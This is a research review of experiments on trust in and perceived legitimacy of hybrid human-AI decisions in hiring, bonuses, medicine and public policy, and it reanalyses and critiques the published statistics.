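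Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which pooling the opinions of doctors and AI models produced more accurate diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases than doctors or models alone, because the doctors and models made different errors that cancelled out. In most hybrid decision support, however, one person reads one recommendation, and how well the pair does depends on that person's judgement of when to follow it.

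The claim that hybrid support makes decisions less accurate is mostly right when hybrid support is compared with a strong automated system, but mostly wrong when it is compared with a person working alone. A company that gives its recruiter a system will probably get better decisions than the recruiter made alone, but adding a recruiter to a system that is already better than the recruiter will probably make decisions worse.

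### Do people expect pairs to do badly?

These results can lower trust only if people know about them or have reached the same view some other way. There seems to be no survey of whether the public thinks a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Researchers' comments on their own findings suggest that most people would guess wrong. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone calls the loss in the 2024 analysis "our most surprising finding" and says many people would have assumed that the combination does quite a bit better. Vaccaro adds that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) also calls the poor performance of human-AI teams "contrary to intuition".

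Schoeffer (2025) notes that researchers and policymakers often recommend keeping a human in the process as the "last line of defense" against AI failures, which assumes that people can correct those failures. Someone who has heard only this argument has no reason to expect a person and a system together to do worse than the system alone.

Learning about the research might not lower trust much either, because the results depend on which member is better. In the hiring experiment, participants who judged the colleague gave higher ability ratings, on average, than those who judged the system. If the colleague is the better recruiter, the 2024 analysis suggests that the pair would beat both of its members, as the buffering account predicts. In the 2026 analysis, however, pairs beat humans alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. Even so, a manager who believes that people are better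 recruiters than machines can read all of this research and find little reason to trust a hybrid less than a human.

The warning from the research is clearer for people who trust the system more than the person. They should expect a human with the last word to spoil some of the system's good answers, so they should trust the hybrid less than the system. For this group, the quality claim and the tool explanation both predict that the hybrid will score below the system.

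People may also distrust hybrids even if they don't believe the pair makes more mistakes. They may think less of a professional who needs a computer's help, or dislike not knowing who really made the decision.

### An error that passed two checks

In the double-failure claim, Kares and colleagues reason that people may expect collaboration to make errors less likely, and so react more strongly when an error occurs anyway. The argument holds only if people believe beforehand that decisions are double-checked, are sure that an error has occurred, and blame the process rather than bad luck.

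Some arithmetic supports the last step. Suppose a colleague working properly lets through 20% of unfair shortlists, while a properly working pair lets through 2%. Suppose also that one process in ten is broken and lets through everything. A manager then learns that an unfair list got through. For the lone colleague, the probability that the process is broken is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36%.

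For the pair, the 0.20 becomes 0.02 and the probability rises to about 85%. Because the pair should almost never let an unfair list through, one that does get through suggests that nobody was really checking, whereas a lone colleague might easily have made an ordinary slip.

However, the manager may initially think that a pair is less likely to be broken. If the manager starts with a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the probability that the pair is broken rises to about 34% after the double failure, no worse than for the colleague. The double failure leaves people trusting the pair less than the colleague only if they expect a working pair to catch far more errors without also being much more confident beforehand that the pair works. Some people might also spread the blame over two members and lose less faith in each.

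The claim also seems to conflict with the idea that people who believe in a double check will excuse a suspicious shortlist, but the two apply to different evidence. Ten men on a list of twelve could be chance, and a manager who trusts the check has some reason to think so. A leaked email in which the recruiter asks for men rules out that explanation. Belief in the double check should therefore protect trust in a hybrid when the evidence is ambiguous and reduce it when the error is plain. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a lopsided list and others proof of discrimination.

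The mostly male shortlist in the hiring experiment was an ambiguous case, since every candidate on it met the requirements. It lowered trust by about 0.46 points on the five-point scale when it came from the colleague and 0.41 when it came from the hybrid. This doesn't support the double-failure claim, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an extra loss of about 0.6 points for the hybrid, which is more than the whole drop for the colleague. Participants also never learned for certain that the list was biased.

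### Inconsistent people and tactless machines

The mixed-faults claim is that when people and machines work together, the faults of both survive into the final decision. It relies on two familiar stereotypes. One is that people are inconsistent, so the same CV may succeed on Monday and fail on Friday. The other is that machines have little understanding of social norms, so a system may wrongly mark down a gap in employment that was due to parental leave.

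The stereotypes don't justify adding the two sets of faults together. In the buffering argument, which rests on nearly the same stereotypes, the system's consistency makes up for the person's moods, and the person's tact makes up for the system's ignorance. Which conclusion is more plausible depends on who does what. If a recruiter scores interviews by gut feeling and a system then ranks the candidates by those scores, the mixed-faults claim is a reasonable fear, because the recruiter's moods affect the ranking and nobody with tact reviews the result. The claim describes the process poorly if the system scores a standard test and the recruiter chooses among the best performers, because each then does the part that suits them.

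Participants in the hiring experiment knew only that the colleague and the system had cooperated, so their ratings reflect their own assumptions about how. If they had assumed the worst of both, they would have rated the hybrid as limited in ability as the system and as biased as the colleague. Participants who saw a balanced shortlist gave the following ratings, where higher scores are better.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Colleague | System | Hybrid | Worst of both |
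|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3.41 | 2.89 | 3.28 | 2.89 |
| Freedom from bias | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.00 | 2.79 |

The hybrid scored between its members on both qualities, and close to the better one on ability. Only about 25 people rated the hybrid with a balanced list, so the scores are imprecise, but they are some evidence against the mixed-faults claim.

### When doubts spread from one part to another

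Research on automation suggests another way a weak member can reduce trust in a strong one. If an operator's trust is system-wide rather than component-specific, one device's failures lower trust in the rest. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability rather than judge each aid separately.

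In further simulations, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016) also found that one unreliable device lowers trust in others (*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*). In practice, this wastes good equipment. If one aid is always right and another is right 70% of the time, an operator who treats both as 85% reliable will needlessly double-check the perfect one and follow the poor one too readily.

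Blending the two records in this way averages them, however, which is a weaker effect than compounding. Trust in the pair would fall between the levels its members deserve. Suppose people would rate a colleague at 4 and a system at 3, but doubts about the system lower the colleague's rating to 3.5. Someone who weights the two equally would then rate the hybrid at 3.25, instead of the 3.5 that the original ratings would give. Combining them reduces trust, but the hybrid still rates above the system. For the hybrid to fall below both, people would have to trust the colleague less than the system after learning that they work together, or expect the collaboration itself to do harm.

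The gauge experiments apply only partly to a pairing of person and machine. Two aids on one screen look alike, and an operator may reasonably assume that the same engineers built both. A recruiter and a ranking program have different origins and tend to fail in different ways, so a fault in the program is weak evidence about the recruiter. In the airline survey by Mehta and Rice, doubts about equipment did spread to staff, but a failed oxygen mask may have made people wonder how the whole airline is run. An employer could face the same suspicion if its hiring software proved biased, because the managers who bought it also hired the recruiter.

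The hiring experiment found no such spread, since participants rated each member of the hybrid about the same as when it worked alone. But they judged a single shortlist and never learned how well either member had done, whereas the people watching gauges saw one aid fail repeatedly. In a fairer test, managers would work with a pair for weeks, see which member made each mistake, and then rate their trust in the one that made none.

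## Experiments that measure trust directly

Kares and colleagues tested the two accounts twice, first with 170 people who judged a shortlist of job applicants and then with 154 who judged a list of employees for a bonus. Both times, people trusted the hybrid about as much as the human and clearly more than the automated system. Researchers who later made similar comparisons in medicine mostly found that people trusted a doctor who worked with AI less than a doctor who worked alone.

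### The two shortlist experiments

In the hiring experiment, participants read a job posting and then saw the twelve preselected candidates. Each candidate had a photo, some strengths and weaknesses, a rating from work references and a number of years' experience. The researchers assigned these details at random, so participants had no reason to think one list was better than another on merit.

The experiment combined three kinds of support with two lists of twelve people, one with six men and six women and the other mostly male. Each participant saw only one of the six combinations. The published method section describes the mostly male list as "10 men and 10 women", which cannot be right for twelve people. Kares and colleagues presumably meant ten men and two women.

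Participants first accepted or rejected the list and gave their reasons. They then rated the fairness of the list, the trustworthiness of its source and their own trust in that source, all from 1 to 5. The trustworthiness score combined ability, benevolence, freedom from bias and transparency. People in the hybrid group answered the trust and trustworthiness questions three times, once each for the pair, the employee and the system.

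The bonus experiment followed the same procedure at a finance and insurance company, where selected employees could earn a bonus of up to 10% of their yearly salary. Revenue and the number of new customers replaced the job references and years of experience. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants trusted the human more than the system here too.

### Trust scores and rejections

The averages below follow from the published regression estimates.

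| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Human | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, balanced list | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Hiring, mostly male list | 2.46 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Bonuses, balanced list | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Bonuses, mostly male list | 2.80 | 2.38 | 3.06 |

The hybrid scored well above the automated system in every row. Across both lists combined, the gap was 0.73 standard deviations in the hiring experiment and 0.71 in the bonus experiment. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person who judged the hybrid would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who judged the automated system about 70% of the time.

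Participants didn't have much confidence in any of the sources, though. In the hiring experiment, even the human colleague scored slightly below the middle of the scale. The wording may partly explain this, since "I would completely trust" is a strong statement to agree with after seeing one list.

Trustworthiness varied less than trust. With a balanced list, the human scored 3.25, the system 3.05 and the hybrid 3.27 in the hiring experiment, and 3.56, 3.28 and 3.57 in the bonus experiment. The hybrid's lead over the system was statistically significant in both experiments, but the human's lead was not, even though the human and the hybrid scored almost the same. This is probably because the hybrid-system comparison included everyone in those two conditions, while the human-system comparison included only those who saw a balanced list.

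The type of support made no significant difference to what participants did with the list. In the hiring experiment, 36% rejected the human's list, 39% the system's and 37% the hybrid's. The figures for bonuses were 27%, 22% and 30%. Participants trusted the system less but accepted its lists about as often. This may be because the risk was imaginary, so even modest trust could outweigh it. Participants could also look through all twelve profiles and judge the list without relying much on its source.

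### Buffering, averaging or a tool

Working together did not detectably change trust in either the employee or the system when each was rated separately. Trust in the employee differed by 0.13 standard deviations in the hiring experiment and 0.09 in the bonus experiment between people who judged an employee working with a system and people who judged an employee working alone. The corresponding differences for the system were 0.02 and 0.21, and none of the four was statistically significant. These results, together with the hybrid's high score, fit poorly with the error-compounding account.

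Giving the human and the system equal weight also fits the results poorly. For a balanced list, it predicts hybrid scores of 2.56 in the hiring experiment and 3.08 in the bonus experiment, but the actual scores were about 0.37 higher in both. Over both experiments and both kinds of list, the hybrid scored about 0.38 points above the midpoint between the human and the system, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. A very uneven average could still fit. If people gave the human four-fifths of the weight, the predicted scores would be too close to the actual ones to distinguish reliably with samples of this size.

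The remaining explanations are buffering, the tool explanation, or an average that the human dominates. Investment advice might help distinguish between them, because people may trust the system more for that task. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which people considered decisions with human involvement more trustworthy than decisions by AI-based systems in every area except financial investment. People who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality also minded the AI less, so a researcher could look for participants with these traits as well as choose a suitable task.

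### How firm is the parity with human support?

Kares and colleagues describe the hybrid as "on par" with the human, but they show only that the two scores did not differ significantly, which is a weaker finding. With a balanced list, the 95% confidence interval for the hybrid's score minus the human's ran from −0.46 to 0.48 in the hiring experiment and from −0.44 to 0.64 in the bonus experiment. Both intervals include a real difference of 0.4 points in either direction. For comparison, the gap between human and system was 0.72 points in one experiment and 0.55 in the other.

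The samples were also smaller than the planned 191 people per experiment, which would have given the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. They recruited 283 people for the hiring experiment, but 104 did not answer all the relevant questions, and further exclusions left 170. The bonus experiment ended with 154. Even 191 would have been too few to establish that two scores are practically equal, which requires deciding in advance how large a difference matters and then showing that the true difference is smaller.

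The two experiments together provide stronger evidence than either alone. Averaged over both experiments and both lists, trust in the hybrid was about 0.11 points higher than trust in the human, and a rough calculation from the published estimates gives an interval of −0.14 to 0.36. Trust in the system, averaged the same way, was about 0.55 points lower than trust in the human. Even at the bottom of the interval, adding a human to the system would close about three-quarters of that gap. Trust in the hybrid is therefore unlikely to be much lower than trust in the human, at least among people like these participants.

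The participants' backgrounds are a bigger worry. About two-thirds were psychology students (64% in the first experiment and 70% in the second), most were women, and their average age was about 25. By the percentages in the paper, roughly 32 of the 170 people in the hiring experiment had ever been on the employer's side of a selection. In the bonus experiment, only three of the 154 had any experience of awarding bonuses. A real manager can face a lawsuit over a biased shortlist and may know well what the company's software gets wrong. It is hard to guess whether these differences would raise or lower trust in the human-automation pair.

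Participants also met the source only once, so the experiments measured first impressions. The experiments did not explain what the "cooperation" involved, either. Kares and colleagues suggest that any human contribution, even simple monitoring, may be enough to raise trust to the level of human-only support, but their experiments can't confirm this because they did not vary the contribution.

One result in the hiring experiment counts against the hybrid, and the paper does not discuss it. The published correlations imply that people who got their list from the human-automation pair considered the list itself about 0.4 points less fair than people who got theirs from a single source did. In the bonus experiment the gap was only about 0.1 points, so the first result may have been chance. The difference is still worth checking in a larger sample, because a manager could trust a pair in general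 but be suspicious of what it produces.

### Reactions to a mostly male list

The mostly male list was meant to look like a trust violation, and it did. In the hiring experiment, 91% of those who saw it noticed the unequal numbers of men and women, and people in both experiments rated it less fair than the balanced list. Trust in the system fell by 0.26 points in the hiring experiment, less than trust in the human or the hybrid. In the bonus experiment, trust fell by 0.55 points for the human, 0.42 for the system and 0.39 for the hybrid.

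The samples were much too small to reliably detect differences this small between the drops. Averaged over the two experiments, the hybrid's score fell about 0.1 points less than the human's, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. This is consistent with the smaller loss that buffering predicts, the larger loss that the double-failure claim predicts, or no difference. The researchers also could not confirm their hypothesis that people would react more strongly to an unbalanced list from a human than to one from a system, although the scores differed in that direction in both experiments.

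Rejections lean the other way. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper's own table.

| Share who rejected the list | Human | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, balanced | 9 of 31 (29%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Hiring, mostly male | 12 of 28 (43%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Bonuses, balanced | 3 of 22 (14%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Bonuses, mostly male | 10 of 27 (37%) | 9 of 27 (33%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

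Switching to the mostly male list raised rejections of the hybrid's list by 26 percentage points in the hiring experiment and 31 in the bonus experiment, compared with 14 and 23 for the human's list. The double-failure claim predicts this larger increase for the hybrid. But the difference between the two increases averages about ten points, with a margin of error of about 25, and a few people deciding differently would have erased it. The trust ratings don't support the claim.

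A biased-looking list probably does change what people do, though nobody can say yet whether it matters who produced it. Among all 154 participants in the bonus experiment, 38% rejected the mostly male list and 12% rejected the balanced one, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. In the hiring experiment the gap was 45% to 31%, which could more easily be luck. Kares and colleagues report that the mostly male list had no significant effect on rejections, but the test they cite covers only participants who judged a human's list, 49 people in the bonus experiment. The overall rejection rates in their text also do not match their table, but the counts above reproduce their regression results, so the table is probably right.

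Ratings of freedom from bias were inconsistent between experiments. In the hiring experiment, the mostly male list left the colleague's rating unchanged but lowered the pair's by 0.39. In the bonus experiment, the colleague's rating fell by 0.67 and the pair's by only 0.11. With about 25 people in each group, this reversal is most likely noise. Kares and colleagues suggest that a single lopsided list may be too weak a signal, and that differences between people and systems might appear only after several in a row.

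### Doctors who work with AI

Most later experiments that include all three kinds of support come from medicine and look at trust from the patient's side. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine visiting a health centre with unexplained symptoms. Each participant read twelve descriptions, in which a doctor alone, a doctor with an AI system, or a chatbot alone handled a problem in cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology or psychiatry. After each description, participants rated statements such as "I have a good feeling when relying on the diagnosis decision."

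Participants trusted the doctor most, the doctor with AI less and the chatbot least, and all three levels differed significantly. The choice between doctor, pair and chatbot accounted for 44% of the variance in trust, compared with 5% for the medical discipline. The same order held for how much participants said they would tell the doctor or chatbot about their health and whether they would follow the treatment. Because trust in the pair fell between trust in the doctor and trust in the chatbot, the result is consistent with averaging or mild compounding but not with buffering.

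Participants trusted the doctor, the chatbot and the doctor with AI less in psychiatry than in the other disciplines, and trust in the doctor with AI fell the most. If people averaged their trust in the doctor and the chatbot with fixed weights, trust in the pair would have fallen by an amount between the other two drops. People must therefore either give the AI more weight in psychiatry or expect the combination itself to do more harm there. Riedl and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, suggesting that patients may feel a psychiatrist who consults a system during the conversation is paying less attention to them. The extra drop was small, accounting for about 1% of the variance, but it is some of the most direct evidence for compounding in any trust experiment.

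The design may have exaggerated the differences. Participants saw the doctor with and without AI in otherwise identical stories, which made the AI hard to overlook, whereas participants in the shortlist experiments saw only one arrangement. People may not object to a system they see on its own, even if they would rate it lower in a direct comparison. The data are from 2022, and attitudes to chatbots may have changed since.

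*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) still found a penalty without using the side-by-side comparison. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked a medical question, on topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux, and received an answer. The first sample was 1,050 people from about 60 countries, and the second was 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Every participant read the same answers, but one group believed that a doctor had written them, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had written them together. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so all three groups were reading hybrid advice.

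In the first study, people rated the answers as less reliable when they thought AI was involved, by 0.28 standard deviations for AI alone and 0.29 for a doctor and AI together. Adding a doctor to the AI therefore did not improve the ratings. The second study found the same pattern and also asked how willing people were to follow the advice, which is closer to trust itself. Both AI labels lowered that willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The labels made no reliable difference to how many participants saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the pair). Saving a link commits people to nothing and may only express curiosity, but as with the shortlists, people's actions differed less than their ratings.

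A smaller experiment puts the hybrid in the same position, close to the AI and below the physician. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen (2025) had 249 people evaluate a consultation about either AIDS or heart disease with a human physician, an AI or a "human-involved AI". Average trust in the diagnosis ranged from 4.78 to 4.85 for the physician, 4.34 to 4.55 for the AI, and 4.39 to 4.56 for the human-involved AI. Guo and Chen had expected the combination to score highest, as the buffering account would predict, because it should combine a machine's speed with a doctor's authority. Explaining the diagnosis raised ratings for all three.

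Each shortlist experiment could have been too small on its own to detect a penalty of this kind. A drop of 0.29 standard deviations would be about 0.28 points on the trust scale that Kares and colleagues used, which is well within the interval for each experiment. But it is outside the rough interval for the two combined, so some of the disagreement with the medical studies is probably real. The medical studies differ from the shortlist experiments in the task, the stakes and whether participants receive advice as a manager or depend on a decision as a patient, and any of these differences could be responsible.

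### Who seems to be in charge

The experiments also described the hybrid differently, and trust in it was roughly higher the more prominent the human was in the description. Kares and colleagues named a human resources employee first and described the system only vaguely, and the hybrid scored like the human. Riedl and colleagues described a physician supported by a chatbot, and the hybrid scored between the human and the AI. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, the hybrid was an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a doctor revised and supplemented, and it scored about as low as the AI. The human-involved AI in Guo and Chen's experiment also sounds like an AI accompanied by a doctor.

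If this explanation is right, people try to work out who is really making the decision and rate the pair mostly as they would rate that member, rather than reacting to the mere presence of two members. The tool explanation would then be a special case for pairs in which the human seems to lead. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trust in a human-AI combination rose significantly once people were assured that humans would always make the decision. Still, the pattern is only suggestive because it comes from four research teams with different tasks and participants, and the penalty doesn't always disappear even when the doctor leads. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and at 3.66 when the physician used it only for administrative work.

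*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) provides better evidence because its experiments varied how the doctor and the AI worked together and kept the rest of the story the same. In the first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, such as a screening for diabetic eye disease or an emergency with a detached retina. One group read about a doctor who used AI that only highlighted features in images of the eye (descriptive support). For a second group, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis (diagnostic support). A third group read about a doctor without AI. The doctor made the final diagnosis in every version.

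Participants trusted the decisions less with diagnostic support than with descriptive support (5.00 compared with 5.37 on a seven-point scale). They also considered the provider less trustworthy (4.93 compared with 5.40). Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly (5.42 and 5.62). A human made the final decision in both versions, so the suggestion that any human contribution is enough for trust looks wrong, at least for patients.

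The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If the doctor read it together with the images, diagnostic support again lowered trust compared with descriptive support. If the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's output, the difference disappeared.

In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would bias the doctor, which is the central fear in the error-compounding argument. They also indicated that they would trust a doctor more if the doctor reached an independent view, and the buffering account depends on that independence too. People may therefore trust a hybrid as much as a doctor alone when they can see two separate judgements, and less when they suspect that the second copies the first. No one has yet run the same test on managers and shortlists, where a company could easily tell a manager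 whether the recruiter had read the files before or after seeing the system's ranking.

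## Perceived legitimacy of political and public decisions

Researchers who study political decisions often divide perceived legitimacy into input, output and throughput legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two, and Vivien Schmidt later added the third.

- Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence on the decision. The council has it if residents elected its members and could speak at a hearing before the vote.
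- Throughput legitimacy comes from the way the council decides, for example by judging every library on the same published criteria.
- Output legitimacy comes from the result. The closure should save the money that the council promised, and residents should find it acceptable.

Legitimacy differs from trust because people can trust a body's competence and still deny its right to decide. Residents might expect an accounting firm to manage the town's money better than the council, but object if the firm chose which library to close, because nobody elected it. They might also accept a decision from a mayor they think is incompetent, because the mayor won the election.

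In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that public authorities using machine learning need more than efficiency and accuracy to be democratically legitimate. On one influential theory, officials' decisions must also serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker and rest on reasons that the public can access. The paper addresses whether an authority is legitimate, whereas experiments measure whether people believe it is.

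### Politicians, an AI system and the EU budget

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared human-only, automated-only and hybrid decision-making. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel each read one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget of about €160 billion.

In the human version, which is roughly the real procedure, the European Commission drafts a budget, and the member states' governments and the elected Parliament debate and, if necessary, change it. In the automated version, an AI system at the European Court of Auditors uses all available data to calculate the best distribution of the money within a few hours. The auditors check the result, and two members of the Commission sign it. In the hybrid version, the AI's proposal replaces the Commission's draft, but politicians still debate, negotiate and adapt it.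 Everyone saw the same chart of spending, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the procedure.

Participants gave all ratings on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, they rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Output legitimacy had two components, goal attainment (whether the process would achieve aims such as better environmental protection) and decision favourability (whether participants accepted the decision, agreed with it and felt satisfied with it).

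The table shows how far the scores for the system and the hybrid were from the score for politicians deciding alone. The last column gives the weight people would have put on the politicians if they had rated the hybrid as a weighted average of the politicians and the system, and expected no loss from combining them.

| Kind of legitimacy | System | Hybrid | Hybrid differs significantly from | Weight on politicians |
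|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.494 | −0.262 | Both | 47% |
| Throughput | −0.346 | −0.070 | The system | 80% |
| Output: goal attainment | −0.223 | −0.083 | Neither | 63% |
| Output: decision favourability | −0.347 | +0.025 | The system | 107% |

The paper's table omits the minus sign from the hybrid's throughput score, but only the negative value fits the reported gap of 0.276 between the hybrid and the system.

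The hybrid scored significantly below the politicians on input legitimacy, although researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that people consider a hybrid as legitimate as human decision-makers. Starke and Lünich state the difference clearly in their summary, but elsewhere they call the hybrid "as legitimate as the existing policy-making process", which may have encouraged the simpler reading.

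The paper also swaps the results of two of its hypotheses about throughput. H2b predicted that politicians would score higher than the hybrid, and H2c predicted that the hybrid would score higher than the system. The results section calls H2b supported and H2c rejected, but the hybrid did not differ significantly from the politicians (p = 0.481) and scored significantly higher than the system (p = 0.004).

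Parity on throughput is also uncertain, because a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from −0.26 to 0.12. The hybrid could therefore have had almost as large a penalty on throughput as on input. Equal-weight averaging would put the hybrid at −0.17, which is also inside the interval. The evidence against averaging is a little stronger for decision favourability, where the hybrid scored about 0.20 above the midpoint between its members, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18.

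The sample was also unusual because participants came from a panel of unpaid volunteers and 59% had a university-level education. Starke and Lünich think such people may be more favourable to the EU, and more familiar with algorithms, than Germans in general.

### Why a second decider may not restore citizens' voice

The buffering argument is strongest for the quality of a decision, because a minister can correct a mistake in an AI's draft budget without losing what the AI contributed.

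The parties to a decision share influence over it, so when an AI drafts the decision, politicians and the voters who elect them lose influence over whatever the draft settles. Adding politicians as second deciders can give citizens some of that influence back, but not all of it unless the politicians ignore the draft and start again.

Participants' descriptions of the procedures fit this explanation. Starke and Lünich asked how large a role politicians played, and the average answers were 4.45 for the human version, 3.41 for the hybrid and 2.63 for the system. The hybrid was therefore about 43% of the way from the system to the politicians. If citizens' sense of influence depends on how much politicians do, the hybrid should keep about 57% of the system's penalty on input legitimacy, which is

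0.57 × (−0.494) ≈ −0.28.

The actual figure was −0.262. The close match may be partly luck, since the two questions measured different things. The same calculation predicts −0.20 for both throughput and decision favourability, but the hybrid scored −0.07 on throughput and +0.03 on decision favourability.

One objection is that citizens lost hardly any formal influence in the hybrid. The AI took over drafting from the Commission, whose members voters do not elect directly, while Parliament and the national governments kept the right to change the draft. Participants may have expected politicians to defer to a draft that a computer had identified as optimal. If so, they had the same worry as the patients who feared that an AI's suggestion would bias their doctor. Starke and Lünich suggest another reason, that people see these systems as even more technocratic and remote from voters than EU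 politicians.

People may also feel they have little influence to lose, as politicians deciding alone scored only 1.90 out of 5 on input legitimacy. A participant who reports having less influence over an AI's draft may be describing the procedure without objecting to it. The hybrid's good score on decision favourability suggests that many participants could see a loss of influence and still accept the budget.

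The loss may not be specific to machines either. In three UK studies, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector* (2024) found that people wanted AI to advise politicians, citizens and human experts, but with considerably less weight than any of them. Participants thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to output legitimacy than to input or throughput legitimacy. A panel of economists who drafted the EU budget might therefore leave citizens feeling just as unheard. To test this, researchers would need to compare politicians who work from an AI's draft with those who work from an expert panel's.

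*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their personal experiences of a policy issue. An interactive display then shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant faced a decision that went against their preference. The AI in this experiment passed on what citizens had said, whereas the budget system calculated an answer without asking them. The experiment did not compare human, automated and hybrid decision-makers, so it shows only that AI can sometimes help people accept a decision they dislike.

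### Choosing sites for wind turbines

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) repeated much of the budget experiment with a larger sample and a more practical decision. In the summer of 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans, selected to match the population in age, gender and education, to judge how a region chooses sites for wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI proposed sites, and a regional authority had to approve them. In the human version, a council of citizens proposed the sites to the same authority.

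The hybrid again scored lower than the human version on input legitimacy, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The two versions were almost level on everything else. The human version scored 0.01 points higher on throughput and 0.06 higher on decision favourability, and the hybrid scored 0.01 higher on goal attainment. The 95% interval for the throughput difference runs from 0.09 points in favour of the hybrid to 0.11 in favour of the human version. This interval is much narrower than the one in the budget experiment and makes a throughput penalty as large as the one on input legitimacy very unlikely.

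The input result is harder to interpret because the human version included a citizens' council and the hybrid did not. The hybrid's AI used data on local residents' acceptance of wind power, but the residents did not meet to discuss the decision. Lünich and colleagues point out that regions rarely use such councils, so the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the hybrid with ordinary planning by officials. The 0.23-point gap may reflect how much people value a council rather than how much they object to using AI.

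There was also no version in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell whether the authority's approval made up for doubts about the AI or participants had few doubts to begin with. Participants saw little difference in automation between the hybrid and human versions, rating the role of technical applications at about 3.6 and 3.2, so the two versions may have received similar ratings without any buffering. The difference was larger in the budget experiment, where participants rated how automated the procedure was at 4.16 for the hybrid and 2.11 for politicians alone.

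One result counts against the tool explanation. Participants who trusted AI more gave higher legitimacy ratings overall, but on throughput and decision favourability this link was stronger for the hybrid than for the human version. If participants had been rating only the authority, the link should have been no stronger for the hybrid, so at least some of them seem to have been judging the AI too.

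Stressing urgency made no detectable difference. Half the participants read a statement in which Germany's economics minister described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Lünich and colleagues thought this might make people more willing to accept AI to get turbines built, or more insistent that humans stay responsible. The statement may have had no detectable effect because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy a security issue for everyone in the sample.

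People may also be more sceptical about AI in the abstract than in a particular case. Lünich and colleagues cite a representative survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people judge AI more pragmatically once they know what it will do and who must approve the result.

### Human oversight of algorithms in public services

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked Americans about five kinds of public decision: which potholes to repair, which schools get state funds, where police patrol, which health services a patient receives from a public insurance programme, and which prisoners get parole. One group of 305 judged decisions by human officials, and another of 294 judged decisions by a computer program. Each person read thirty short descriptions and rated the statement "This decision is legitimate" on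 a slider from −100 to 100.

Every description included an error rate between 10% and 50%, such as "the wrong prisoner remains in prison" in 20% of cases. Descriptions of the computer program also specified whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, had only notified citizens that a program made the decision, or had done neither. The program with professional oversight counts as hybrid support here, although the descriptions gave no details of what the overseer did.

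The program with human oversight had the highest average rating (8.94), followed by the program with notification (−3.86), human officials (−8.72) and the program with neither safeguard (−26.39). The overseen program, a hybrid, therefore scored above both the human and the automated system, as strong buffering predicts.

The supervised program's lead over human officials is probably exaggerated. Waldman and Martin compared descriptions of a supervised program with descriptions of unsupervised officials. Different participants also rated the program and the officials, and the two groups may have used the slider differently.

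The descriptions also varied the data source. In about half of them, the decision relied on people's online browsing behaviour, which lowered the scores of human officials by 22.76 points and those of the program by only 8.33. Without these penalties, the officials' average would rise to about 3 and the overseen program's to about 13, narrowing the program's lead from 18 points to about 10.

The comparison between the overseen program and the one that only notified citizens is more reliable because the same people rated both. Waldman and Martin found that oversight tended to help more for more important decisions, although they had predicted the opposite.

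| Decision | Importance in an earlier survey | Gain from oversight over notification |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | −8.0 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| School funds | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Health services | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Parole | 66.2 | 19.0 |

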